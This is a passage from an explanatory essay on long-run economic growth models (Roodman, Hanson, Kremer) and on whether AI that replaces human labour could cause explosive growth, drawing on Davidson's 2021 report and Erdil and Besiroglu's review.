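Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, an economy ten times larger grows about 3.5 times faster (10^0.55). The data reject constant exponential growth over the 12,000 years as a whole by a wide margin.

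Roodman's fitted model still predicts that output will become infinite. Starting from output in 2019, the median year is 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69. The range covers only uncertainty within the model, not the possibility that the model is wrong. Roodman tried three other samples, with annual data after 1950 or with estimates back to a million years ago, and got median years of 2041, 2060 and 2073. With both series cut off at 2000 for a fair comparison, switching to an older output series by the economist Brad DeLong moved the median from 2031 to 2022, which has already passed.

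The solution above explains why the date is so near. At 2019's level of output, Roodman's fitted equation implies growth of about 7% a year. Starting from that rate, with B at 0.55, output becomes infinite in about 26 years, in the mid-2040s. But the world economy grew by only about 3% in 2019. Starting from 3%, the same formula gives 61 years, or about 2080. The fitted equation's date is therefore about 35 years earlier because the equation starts from a growth rate that the world has not reached.

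The next table compares the two growth rates for earlier periods. The first column of figures shows the growth rate the fitted equation implies at the start of each period, without shocks, and the second shows the average growth rate in Roodman's series.

| Period | Fitted equation, % a year | Actual, % a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1000 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 1700 to 1820 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 1820 to 1870 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
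| 1870 to 1913 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| 1960 to 1970 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 2010 to 2019 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

Growth was faster than the equation implies for about two and a half centuries after 1700 and has been much slower more recently. Yet the data closely follow a straight line on Roodman's best-known graph. Both axes are logarithmic, and time is measured back from 2047, so the 90 years from 1947 to 2037 take up as much room as the nine centuries before them. On such a scale, an economy can grow at half or three times the predicted rate and still lie near the line.

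Roodman ran a stricter test himself, fitting the model only to data up to 1700 and then simulating many possible histories from 1700 to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of them. He repeated the test for later dates, using only the data before each one, and output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. Output was at a low percentile in all four tests from 1990 onwards. If the model were right, the percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 with no pattern over time. The run of high percentiles suggests that the industrial revolution broke with the earlier trend, as it would in a rival account in which growth jumped several times instead of accelerating smoothly.

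Roodman's fit to population alone shows how much the predicted date of infinite population depends on the last few data points. He applied the method he had used for output to population data up to 2019, which include half a century of falling growth rates. The median year was 2175, with a standard error of 48 years, whereas the 1960 paper had put it in 2026.

### Roodman's reading of the infinity

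Roodman presents the 2047 date as evidence about the past, not as a forecast. He calls his exercise an outside view, a term from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky for judging a case by the record of similar cases rather than by its own details. The inside view, based on slowing population growth and steady gains in income per person, is that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. He thinks each view should temper the other.

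His case for taking the curve seriously rests partly on theory. He derives the one-variable rule from a standard growth model in which every input grows through reinvestment. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If a generation's investment doubles all four inputs, output rises to 4, because doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output and doubling technology doubles it again. With four times the output, the next generation can add four units to each input instead of one, which raises each input from 2 to 6 and output from 4 to 36. Output grows fourfold in the first generation and ninefold in the second.

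Solow avoided this by assuming labour and technology grow at fixed rates regardless of output. Roodman objects that over thousands of years both clearly depended on output. His example assumes they still depend on it, although higher output no longer increases population in the richest countries, which may be why growth stopped accelerating.

Roodman treats the prediction of infinite output as a sign that the model leaves out something that starts to matter as growth speeds up. For instance, new technology takes time to spread, and this alone would keep output finite, though it could still become enormous. People would also change how much they save and invest as growth sped up. And production uses up energy and natural resources. When he added a stock of natural resources that economic activity depletes, his simulated economy took off as before, ran its resources down and then collapsed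 to almost nothing.

If the long-run pattern continues, Roodman expects another economic explosion, most plausibly through AI, but he thinks a collapse is also possible, and perhaps a complicated path between the two. He concludes that a model which resembles the long run of history will tend to explode or collapse, and that one which settles into steady growth leaves out something important. This conclusion depends much less on the data than the 2047 date does, because it requires only that the growth rate has tended to rise with the size of the economy over the long run. The 12,000-year record supports that even if the early figures are rough. The conclusion gives no date for the next acceleration, and the slower growth since the 1970s counts against any date that comes from extending the curve.

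## Was past growth one acceleration or several separate jumps?

When Roodman fitted his curve only to data up to 1700, it predicted far too little world output for 1820. The error could be chance variation around one smooth trend, or the economy could have grown at one slow, steady rate for thousands of years before switching to a faster one. Hanson had already built a model of this second kind in 2000.

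### Hanson's growth modes

Nobody recorded incomes in the ancient world, so DeLong estimated them from population growth. Among very poor people, a little more income means slightly faster population growth. These estimates let him extend a series of world output back to one million BCE. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures with newer estimates, starting with about ten thousand people two million years ago, and fitted his model to the resulting 54 data points.

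In the simplest version, world output is the sum of several terms, each growing exponentially at its own constant rate. At first, nearly all output comes from a slow-growing term that starts out much larger than the others. If a second term starts at a thousandth of that size and doubles every 860 years, it takes about 8,600 years to catch up and barely affects total growth for most of that time. Total growth then rises to the second term's rate.

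Hanson needed four terms for a good fit. One of them, which doubles every 58 years, has no obvious counterpart in history. It seems to be there only because a plain sum makes the change from farming to industry too abrupt. He therefore preferred a second version, which combines an old mode x and a new mode y as

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the plain sum. A larger a makes the switch sharper, and an a near 0 spreads it over a long period. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming, because hunting and farming competed for the same land and workers, and at 0.09 for the change from farming to industry, where progress in each helped the other.

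| Mode | Doubling time, four-term sum | Largest term from | Doubling time, preferred version | Largest term from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2 million BCE | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both versions have an average error of less than 2%, compared with 10% for Hanson's best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But each version has eight adjustable numbers, while a hyperbola like von Foerster's has three. Growth since 2000 has also been slower than either version implies. The preferred version gives farming and industry equal weight in 2020, so it implies growth of about 5.5% that year, the average of their two rates. The four-term sum implies about 4.7%. World output grows by about 3% a year.

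Hanson also considered why the economy had not grown faster earlier. Perhaps a new mode can start only once the economy reaches a certain size, or perhaps the chance of discovering one rises with the number of people trying. He looked for signs of the industrial mode inside the older economy and found one in science. The number of scientific journals had doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was doubling about once a century.

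### A forecast of growth in weeks

Hanson then asked what would happen if the next jump resembled earlier ones. In his preferred version, the doubling time shortened by a factor of roughly 150 to 240 at each of three jumps. He counted the growth of animal brains over 550 million years as the mode before hunting. If industry's doubling time of 6.3 years shortened by the same factors, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. The four-term version includes some smaller jumps and gives doubling times from 18 days to four years.

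The dates vary just as much. Hanson assumed that output grows by a similar factor in each mode before the next one begins. In his preferred version, this put the next jump in 1976 or 1996, both already past, or in 2072 if industry lasted for as many doublings as brain growth had. Another way of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120.

Hanson checked the method by fitting both versions to data up to 1900. The four-term sum forecast that output would grow 35-fold over the next century, and it grew 37-fold. The preferred version forecast only 22-fold growth, because it put the shift to industry around 2060 instead of 2020. He concluded that his growth rates were more reliable than his dates. In May 2000 he wrote that anyone who accepted the model would find a dramatic change within a century "hard to escape". In an abstract that December, he wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" one.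 The weaker wording is fairer, since the model has only two or three past jumps to draw on.

### How weak the early figures are

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, asked whether anyone knows enough about ancient growth to choose between such models. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BCE to 400 BCE to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He also thought the figures for 1 to 1500 CE were too unreliable to show whether growth was speeding up.

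Economic historians have since made the same complaint. Kremer, Hanson and Roodman all took most of their early population figures from McEvedy and Jones's 1978 atlas, so the three did not test their ideas on independent data. In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane writes that the atlas's figures before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries, and that McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population from their view of the country's economy. A test of whether larger populations grew faster therefore partly tests what McEvedy and Jones believed in 1978. The problem also affects research well beyond AI strategy. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Oded Galor rely heavily on the atlas too, according to the Long Now Foundation.

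Paul Christiano, who had read Garfinkel's draft, accepted this part of the argument in a reply under the post and showed how much depends on the estimate of growth after the year 1. Suppose output rose fivefold between the years 1 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have risen 13,000-fold, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if output only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold rise in the earlier period, which is much more plausible.

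In Roodman's series, for example, output grew by about 0.04% a year between 10,000 BCE and the year 1. If output then rose fivefold by 1700, which is Christiano's figure, it grew by about 0.095% a year over that period. Doubling the estimate of output in the year 1 changes these rates to 0.046% and 0.054%, which nearly eliminates the acceleration. An error like this could not remove the later rise to today's 3%.

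Figures for the time before farming are even less reliable. Hanson's model starts with 10,000 people two million years ago. DeLong's notes for a graduate course, *WEEK 2* (2026), start with 10,000 foragers 75,000 years ago. If the world had about 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, as Roodman's series implies, DeLong's starting point means that foragers doubled their numbers about every 7,000 years, rather than every 224,000 as in Hanson's model. These figures are round, and the early population estimates rest partly on genetics. A commenter on Garfinkel's post pointed out that genetic methods estimate "effective" population size, which depends on genetic diversity and can fall while the number of people rises. Garfinkel agreed that his own genetic data probably could not show how total population had changed. The same problem affects Hanson's hunting mode.

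Some researchers still see a smooth curve in such estimates. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, concludes that population never stagnated and so never had to escape from stagnation. Such a curve is no more reliable than the early estimates behind it, however well it fits them.

### Did growth speed up before 1700?

Garfinkel also analyzed the existing figures at face value. He estimated B, which measures how strongly size raises growth in the rule from the previous section, from population figures starting in 10,000 BCE, adding later figures one at a time. The estimate did not become clearly greater than 0 until he included data up to about 1750. With data up to 1700, the likely range was about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0, the value for steady exponential growth, but excludes 1, the value Kremer's theory requires.

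If longer intervals get more weight, as they arguably should, B is instead clearly above 0 for most of the period. But this depends mainly on the interval from 10,000 to 5000 BCE, when farming began. Without that interval, B is again indistinguishable from 0 until roughly the industrial revolution.

He argued that Kremer's estimate from the whole record could not settle the question either. If a world had no growth before 1700 and steady 2% growth afterwards, a regression on its data would also give B greater than 0, although its growth rate changed only once.

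Roodman answered that Garfinkel had concentrated on the wrong value, since growth accelerates for any B greater than 0 and evidence against B = 1 is therefore not evidence against acceleration. Garfinkel agreed that B > 0 was the more important hypothesis, and said he had begun with B = 1 and never fully revised the document. His range for B up to 1700 includes both 0 and values well above it, so it doesn't settle whether B was above 0.

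Roodman also complained that critics had not stated a statistical model. If someone claims only that population follows a certain curve plus random error, any curve will "fit", even the outline of Manhattan's skyline, because the error can be whatever is left over. The claim becomes testable only with assumptions about the errors, for example that each is independent of the last. A wrong curve can then be detected because it is too low or too high for many dates in a row. Roodman thought Kremer had done better on this point than nearly everyone else, because he had checked his errors for such patterns. Garfinkel ignored those checks when he imagined a world with a single break.

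Garfinkel conceded that he had never said what would count as confirmation. Given perfect data, he would now require that B, estimated from 5000 BCE to 1700, not be significantly below 0.5. Roodman conceded that, with data this bad, elaborate mathematics may not give more insight than verbal argument. He also found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes.

### Evidence from radiocarbon

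Archaeologists also estimate ancient populations by radiocarbon-dating charcoal, bones and other remains. They treat the number of remains from each period as a sign of how many people lived then, after correcting for the loss of older material. Garfinkel reviewed published studies of several regions. Most of their graphs show a burst of growth within a few thousand years, which the researchers often attribute to intensive farming, and many then show flat or falling populations. During the bursts, populations grew about as fast as the world is thought to have grown between 1 and 1500. If so, that pace was not new, which weakens the case for a slow, continuous rise.

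Garfinkel relied on the studies' graphs and summary figures and did no statistical analysis of his own. He thought there was about a one-in-three chance that radiocarbon evidence was nearly useless for choosing between the two accounts. Christiano trusted it less, because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind, so a sudden increase in remains may not reflect a sudden increase in population. He had also simulated models in which growth is continuous but random, and found that a single run often looks like two unrelated trends joined together.

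Other radiocarbon work casts doubt on Hanson's first jump. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* (Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, 2015) reports that early farming populations in Europe grew at the same rate as forager populations in North America at the time. Archaeology's *Analysis Suggests Farming Not Responsible for Population Boom* (2015) gives a rate of 0.041% a year for the foragers, who lived in Wyoming and Colorado. At that rate, a population doubles in about 1,700 years, which is much closer to Hanson's farming mode than to his hunting mode. Foragers cannot have grown this fast for long, since ten thousand people would have become two billion within 30,000 years. Their low average growth over two million years must therefore include long periods of no growth or decline, rather than the slow, steady expansion that Hanson's model describes.

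### The industrial revolution as a single break

In a later addition to his post, Garfinkel described two accounts of the industrial revolution. In one, the forces behind growth stayed the same from the beginning of farming until the twentieth century, and growth sped up mainly because the population grew. In the other, those forces changed because some barrier fell or a new feedback loop began. He leaned towards the second account and said he knew of no prominent economic historian who favoured the first.

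The economic historian Robert Allen offers an explanation of the second kind. In Garfinkel's summary, expanding trade raised wages in England, which also had unusually cheap coal. Machines that burned coal to save labour therefore paid for themselves there but might not have elsewhere. Making and improving them encouraged organised research, and growth became self-sustaining and spread to other countries.

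Geography is Garfinkel's best evidence for this view. China had about 30 times as many people as Britain and was similarly advanced, yet historians think it made almost no technological progress while Britain industrialised. If more people simply meant more ideas, industrialisation should have been more likely to start in China. Garfinkel also points out that before fossil fuels, nearly all energy came from plants that people ate, fed to animals or burned, so each person could use only a little.

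Christiano thought this evidence weaker than it looks. China's population more than doubled between 1700 and 1800, so China was perhaps not far behind. Garfinkel replied that maize and potatoes from the Americas had let Chinese farmers cultivate poor land, while incomes fell and industry shrank. Christiano accepted that the boom was probably temporary, but thought China had a good chance of innovating rapidly again within 500 years. In a model covering 12,000 years, a delay of that length is ordinary random variation. Garfinkel noted that when Roodman's fitted model was rerun from 10,000 BCE, growth took off before the year 1 in about a quarter of the runs. Because the model allows such a wide range of dates, it is compatible with almost any account of what happened in Britain, so the British case can do little to confirm or refute it.

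Christiano also objected to Garfinkel's list of seven differences between farming and industrial economies, which included energy, transport, education and organised research. If all seven matter and changed at different times, growth should have risen gradually, so a single break requires some reason for them to change together. Garfinkel answered that each may have set off the next, though he admitted that he had never found historians' accounts of this chain fully satisfying. Roodman added that economists' "technology" already includes institutions and culture, and that larger populations may also improve these faster by trying more arrangements.

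More recent work on England supports a break, but an earlier and smaller one than is usually described. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimated productivity from wages while allowing for the plagues that made workers scarce. They found that productivity did not grow from 1250 to 1600, then grew 2% a decade until 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. They attribute much of the faster growth in output during the industrial revolution to the falling importance of land in production. People cannot accumulate land, so as land became less important, output responded more strongly to the inputs they can accumulate. However, England is only one country, and hyperbolic growth also implies a rate before 1600 so slow that it would be hard to distinguish from zero.

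Anton Howes, an economic historian who studies the industrial revolution, has a view that fits neither model neatly. He wrote that every invention gives the economy a limited boost. For example, the first farms to replace ploughs with tractors gain most, and the gains end when every farm has a tractor. Growth looks smooth when such boosts come close together and stops when they are far apart. Their effect also depends on the sector. Even a major manufacturing improvement in 1300 would hardly have raised total output, because nearly everyone farmed. On this view, invention could accelerate for centuries without showing up in estimates of world output.

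### The odds of another rise

Evidence that growth came in jumps would not rule out another jump. Roodman observed that Hanson's reasoning leads back to a singularity. If each mode grows about a hundred times faster than the last and multiplies output a few hundred-fold, the next one lasts a few months, the one after that about a day, and infinitely many fit into less than a year. He also doubted the theory behind such models, because Hanson's sum of growth modes, taken literally, means that the seeds of the industrial revolution already existed two million years ago, growing too slowly to notice. Garfinkel pointed to economic models in which growth takes off once technology is mature enough for industry to overtake farming. Those models explain one takeoff but don't predict how often others will occur.

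Christiano thought continuous acceleration was the better starting assumption, because a model with three separate exponentials needs more adjustable numbers and fits the data after 1500 badly. Garfinkel replied that a jump spreading from country to country would look gradual in world totals, and that crops from the Americas gave population a one-off boost in that period. They disagreed less about the future. On whether the past points to a coming acceleration, Christiano's answer was "maybe, maybe not". Garfinkel accepted that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should put the chance of at least one more jump, at some point, above 50%. Davidson calls a similar argument the ignorance perspective. Growth has risen greatly in the past, so even people who trust no explanation of why should give some probability to its rising again.

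The estimated chance of another jump this century depends on whether past jumps are counted per year or per doubling of output. Two jumps in 12,000 years is one per 6,000 years, or about a 2% chance per century. Christiano preferred to count by doublings because he thought changes in growth come from economic activity, not the passing of time. Output has doubled about 15 times since 10,000 BCE, so there has been roughly one jump for every eight doublings. At 3% growth the economy doubles about four times in a century, which raises the chance to around 40%. Christiano would lower such a figure to account for the slowing growth of recent decades. Two jumps are too few to show which way of counting is right.

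## Why would AI that replaces labour make growth accelerate?

Counting past jumps in growth gives only rough odds of another, but Davidson's 2021 report offers a reason to expect one. For most of history, more output led to more people, and he argues that this helped growth speed up. AI that could do human work would bring back the same effect, because people can build more machines when they produce more.

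### The loop that broke around 1880

In Kremer's model, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. In the richest countries this loop broke around 1880 with the demographic transition. Since then, rising output there has made people richer and better educated but has not led them to have larger families.

The timing roughly fits. Davidson sees clear acceleration in the output of the United States, England and France in data from 1700 or 1800 onwards, and very little in data from 1900 onwards. World output kept accelerating for longer because poorer countries were catching up.

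The acceleration may instead have ended because ideas became harder to find. The rule about accumulable inputs helps to compare the two explanations. Suppose output doubles and people keep spending the same shares of it on machines and research. If the returns to research (r) are 0.32, as in the American economy, doubling research effort eventually multiplies technology by 2^0.32, or about 1.25. If 0.32 plus the exponents of the other accumulable inputs is more than 1, output will more than double in response and growth will accelerate. The table shows the results of this test for exponents that Davidson uses.

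| Economy | Accumulable inputs besides technology | Sum of their exponents | Sum plus 0.32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming, land's exponent 1/3 | people, machines | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Farming, land's exponent 0.1 | people, machines | 0.9 | 1.22 |
| Rich countries since 1880 | machines | 0.4 | 0.72 |
| AI does all human work, land's exponent 0.1 | machines, including AI | 0.9 | 1.22 |

The sum for machines and research alone is well below 1. Including people raises it above 1 unless land's exponent is as high as one third, the highest value Kremer considered. On these figures, the demographic transition was enough to end the acceleration, but the difficulty of finding ideas probably was not.

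But the test assumes that r was always about 0.32. Roodman's method implies an r of about 1.25 for the data since 10,000 BCE and 0.43 for the data since the year 1000. If r had stayed at 1.25, growth would have kept accelerating after 1880 even without extra people, so the returns to research may have fallen as well. Davidson accepts that the reason growth stopped accelerating is uncertain. The last row of the table depends only on the present value of r and on AI being able to do all the work.

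### Growth when machines do all the work

Davidson imagines that Google announces robots that can do any task a human worker can, for less money. Total labour is then human labour plus robot labour, and firms can increase the robot part by investing. In Solow's model, extra machines soon add little because nobody is free to run them. Robots could run them. Labour in effect becomes a kind of capital, the exponents α and 1 − α add up to 1, and the model simplifies to

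Y = A × K

Here K includes the robots, and A is the output that one unit of capital produces in a year. If people invest a share s of output and a share d of the capital wears out each year, then

growth rate of K = s × A − d

K does not appear on the right-hand side, so growth no longer fades as capital accumulates.

Suppose A is 1/3, so the capital stock is worth three years of output, roughly as in rich countries today. If people invest 25% of output and 5% of capital wears out each year, capital grows by 8.3% − 5%, or about 3.3% a year. Output grows at the same rate as long as technology stays the same. So in this model, replacing workers lets the economy grow indefinitely without new ideas or more people, but it does not by itself bring growth of 30% a year.

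If A rises by 2% a year, output grows 2 points faster than capital, because each unit of capital also produces more. Output growth therefore starts at about 5.3%. After 35 years A has doubled, and capital grows by 11.7% a year. Output growth passes 30% after about 69 years, and capital growth does so after about 72. By then A is 1.4, so the economy produces output equal to its whole capital stock in less than nine months. In Solow's model, if technology made capital and labour together 2% more productive each year, output per person would grow by only about 3% a year, for ever, with the extra point coming from added capital.

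In this example the growth rate rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date. Growth accelerates more if AI also does the research. Suppose research effort rises in proportion to output, r is 0.32, and technology again starts out improving by 2% a year. Technology then improves faster as the economy grows, and output growth passes 30% a year after about 41 years instead of 69. Output now follows a hyperbolic curve, which means that in the model it becomes infinite at a finite date.

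Land or any other fixed input weakens these results. In one of Davidson's models, land has an exponent of 0.1 and technology improves at a fixed rate. Under full automation, growth settles at nine times that rate, or 18% a year if technology improves by 2% a year. Growth of 30% therefore requires faster technical progress, or machines that can replace land as well as labour. If AI also does the research, growth accelerates even with land included, as the table shows.

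### What the standard models require

This part of the argument uses models that economists built to explain growth since 1900, and does not rely on the ancient data that Garfinkel questioned. It changes one assumption in those models, how easily capital can replace labour, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is below 1, labour is essential, and a fixed workforce limits output however many machines people build. If it is above 1, enough machines can make up for any shortage of workers, and that limit disappears. This condition is weaker than requiring robots to match people at everything.

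It also matters where the replacement happens. Davidson works through three cases:

- If the elasticity is above 1 in the production of goods, and doubling capital and labour doubles output, growth accelerates as technology improves.
- If it is above 1 only in research, growth accelerates for good only if φ is above 0. Estimates for the whole American economy put φ at about −2.
- If it is above 1 in both, growth accelerates even when φ is −2 and land has an exponent of 0.1.

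In a simpler model, with the elasticity fixed at 1, growth accelerates once capital's share of income passes about 75% in both production and research, compared with about 40% now. Davidson thinks this is unlikely within two decades but possible by 2100.

He gives most weight to models that divide work into tasks, in which growth depends on how fast machines take over those tasks. He concludes that explosive growth would require AI that greatly speeds up automation across a very wide range of tasks, including research and the introduction of new technologies. Even then, some tasks that are hard to automate might hold growth down.

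Davidson drew some of these models from Trammell and Korinek's survey. According to the summary of that survey in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), AI raises growth moderately in some models, raises the growth rate without limit in others, and in others makes output approach infinity at a finite date. The routes to these outcomes include machines that replace labour more easily, the automation of separate tasks and more productive research. AI might also change how much people save, for example by concentrating wealth among those who save most. Davidson considers changes in saving and in how people discover ideas more speculative than the replacement of labour. The survey shows that acceleration does not depend on the details of a single model, but the models share much of their structure, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same number of independent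 tests would be.

### The missing reason for steady growth

A good theory of why growth should stay steady would be strong evidence against an explosion. Davidson looked for one and kept finding knife-edge conditions, such as φ = 1 in Romer's model. Models without research have them too. In a 1962 model by Marvin Frankel, each worker becomes more productive as capital per worker rises, and growth is steady only if doubling capital per worker exactly doubles productivity. Davidson asks why it should not multiply productivity by 1.9 or 2.1. Solow wrote of this kind of model that one "would have to believe in the tooth fairy to expect that kind of luck". In Robert Lucas's 1988 model, growth is steady only if people who know twice as much can learn exactly twice as fast.

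A φ of exactly 1 means that the help researchers get from old ideas outweighs the loss of easy discoveries by exactly the right amount, although the two effects have unrelated causes. Davidson compares this to breaking one tennis player's arm and the other's leg and expecting an even match. Jakub Growiec proved in 2007 that a wide class of models can produce steady growth only under some knife-edge condition.

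The proof leaves open that some of these conditions are plausible. If people copied every factory, worker and plot of land, output should exactly double, because the copies would work as well as the originals. A feedback can also keep growth steady. In a model by Oded Galor and David Weil, faster growth leads parents to have fewer, better-educated children, which slows growth again. Davidson doubts this explanation because the United Nations expects fertility to keep falling. But he still gives a 20–25% probability that income per person in the leading countries will grow by about 2% a year until 2100, even if population growth slows.

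Y = AK is itself a knife-edge model, as the example with land shows. With an exponent of 0.9 on capital instead of 1, the growth rate levels off at 18% instead of rising forever. The knife-edge argument therefore counts against any theory whose long-run prediction depends on one exact value, whether it predicts steady growth or something more dramatic. Davidson takes the argument as a reason to consider a wider range of futures, including both stagnation and explosion, rather than as a core part of his case for explosive growth.

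### Davidson's probabilities

Someone who distrusts all these models can still reason from the historical record of growth, as the previous section described. According to the figures Davidson uses, world growth first exceeded 0.03% a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. Anyone who assumed growth could not exceed its past rates would have been wrong each time, although the two early figures are uncertain.

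Davidson estimated dates from this record using a variant of Roodman's model that starts from actual recent growth, about 3%, instead of the 7% that Roodman's equation implies. The variant divides history into periods in which output rises by a fixed factor, and records how much the growth rate changed from each period to the next. It then draws future changes at random from that list, favouring recent ones. In the past, the growth rate rose by about 40% on average when output doubled. The median date for 30% growth is 2093, compared with 2044 in Roodman's model. Davidson's model gives a 10% chance that 30% growth arrives by 2036 and a 15% chance that it never does. Davidson does not take the exact numbers seriously, because the model only extrapolates the historical pattern and leaves out both the demographic transition and AI.

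The economists in the most thorough survey Davidson could find were far more confident that growth would stay low. On average they expected output per person to grow by 2.1% a year until 2100, and no one's 90th percentile was above 6%. But the survey showed them only twentieth-century data and did not ask about AI. They rated their own expertise on the question at about 6 out of 10. Davidson finds their answers the most compelling evidence for continued slow growth, though he notes that nobody recorded their reasons.

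He puts the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time for explosive growth by 2100 above 30%, and the chance that such AI then leads to explosive growth above one third. Multiplying the two gives a chance of more than 10% that explosive growth happens by 2100. This is a lower bound, and elsewhere in the report he puts his estimate at about 30%. The forecasts he drew on for the arrival of AI differed widely. In an earlier study, he put the chance of human-level AI by 2080 at about 15%, while Cotra put it at about 70%.

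Without such AI, he expects economic growth to slow as population growth slows. He gave at least a 25% chance to a slow outcome in which, by 2100, the world economy grows about 1.4% a year and so takes about 50 years to double.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

Two years later, Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed the arguments on both sides, also with support from Open Philanthropy, and they revised the review in 2024. They count growth as explosive only if annual world output is at least 30% above its previous peak, so recovery from a disaster does not qualify.

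Their case for explosive growth starts with the sum of the exponents of capital and AI labour. With r at 0.32, growth accelerates if that sum exceeds 0.68. They consider this likely, since doubling every physical input should double output, which implies a sum of 1.

They also ask whether growth could reach 30% without any new technology, simply because people build AI workers quickly. This depends on what an AI worker costs. They take an estimate that the human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 calculations a second, and work out from the price of chips in 2023 that matching it would cost about $15,000 per worker. They then fit a production function to American data, with an exponent of 0.7 on labour and 0.3 on capital. If people invest in the best mix of AI workers and other machines, growth before wear and tear is

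growth rate = 1262 × s ÷ c^0.7

where s is the share of output invested and c is the cost of one AI worker in dollars. With c at $15,000, investing 20% of output gives growth of 30%. In the terms of the Y = AK model, A is then about 1.5, roughly five times the present American ratio of output to capital.

Growth depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. If an AI worker needs ten times as much computing power, which is at the high end of the brain estimates, c rises to $150,000 and growth falls to about 6%. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the price of computing power halves about every two and a half years, which would bring the cost back to $15,000 in roughly eight years. They leave out the cost of robot bodies. An industrial welding robot costs on the order of $100,000, and if every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 7%. They also treat wear and tear as negligible, although their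 chip price assumes that a chip lasts three years. If capital lost 30% of its value each year, people would have to invest 40% of output, which some East Asian countries have done.

Doubling the number of people and machines doubles output without new products. If the added workers are AIs, however, the same number of people would have to consume twice as much each, and they might not be able to use so much more of the same things. Erdil and Besiroglu grant that this could make explosive growth significantly harder if AI did not speed up research, but argue that raising everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would multiply output many times with existing technology.

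Their remaining argument is that even a one-time gain could be explosive while it lasts. They estimate that output could rise a hundredfold if machines took over 90% of tasks, even if the other 10% were essential and people still had to do them. A hundredfold rise means growth of 58% a year if spread evenly over ten years, or 6% a year if spread over 80. They trust this argument less than the others because it assumes practically unlimited machine labour in the automated tasks and does not specify how long the change would take.

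They then judge how likely each of nine objections is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Countries compete, and training gets cheaper | 10–33% |
| Land, energy or slow investment limits output | Built-up land could grow nearly a hundredfold, and energy use more | 10–33% |
| Automation takes too long | Going from early to full automation should take 40 years at most, and the last tasks add most | 10–33% |
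| AI is too unreliable or hard to control | It would probably leave too few tasks to people to matter | 10–33% |
| Statistics miss the growth | Past revisions of output figures show no consistent bias | 10–33% |
| Research proves harder than expected | More AI workers could be enough | 1–10% |
| People prefer human services | Output could rise eightfold even if a quarter of tasks stayed human | 1–10% |
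| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | None of them made labour accumulable | 1–10% |
| Physical limits | They are too far away to matter this century | 1–10% |

These ranges are judgements, and some of the replies are stronger than others. On regulation, Erdil and Besiroglu note that Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers spread the technology anyway until Britain repealed the bans in the 1840s. However, a rule can keep growth below 30% a year without stopping a technology if it spreads the gains over enough years. For a hundredfold gain, about 18 years would be enough. The reply about physical limits is much stronger because it rests on measured quantities. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that people use only around 0.01% of the solar energy that reaches the Earth.

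Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the objections are likely to hold or fail together, so the ranges cannot simply be multiplied. If large numbers of AI systems turn out to be very good at solving problems, they will find ways around shortages of land, difficult tasks and failures of control alike. If they turn out to be less useful, several obstacles will probably remain at once. The chance that none of the objections applies is therefore higher than the 24% or so it would be if they were independent and each had the probability in the middle of its range.

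The review concludes that if AI can do nearly all human work, explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", which on its scale means 33–66%. It considers any figure below 20% unreasonably low. Its introduction also gives about even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen this century, a much bolder claim because it includes the arrival of the AI. The review argues only for the conditional estimate and refers readers to other work for the rest. That estimate is close to Davidson's, which put the chance above one third. Most of the gap between his overall estimate of 10% and the review's even odds comes from different views on how likely such AI is to arrive in time.

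## What did the economists who reviewed the 2021 report accept and reject?

Open Philanthropy published eight reviews alongside Davidson's 2021 report, several with his replies and the reviewers' answers. According to Davidson, the economists Benjamin Jones, Dietrich Vollrath and Paul Gaggl and the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner reviewed the final version. Korinek, Growiec, Trammell and Garfinkel reviewed earlier drafts, and he changed the report a good deal after some of these reviews.

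The reviewers were judging Davidson's estimate of a roughly 30% chance of explosive growth, meaning that income per person grows by more than 30% a year for more than ten years. He put the chance of a "virtual worker", an AI that can do any remote job as well as a top human worker, at about 45% by 2080. He put the chance that AI able to replace human workers tends to drive explosive growth at about 80%, and the chance that no unforeseen bottleneck then prevents it at about 75%. These multiply to 27%, and a small allowance for explosive growth without such AI accounts for the rest. Davidson wrote that on another day he might say 15% or 60%. The accompanying blog post, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson 2021), gives about 25%.

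### The mechanism

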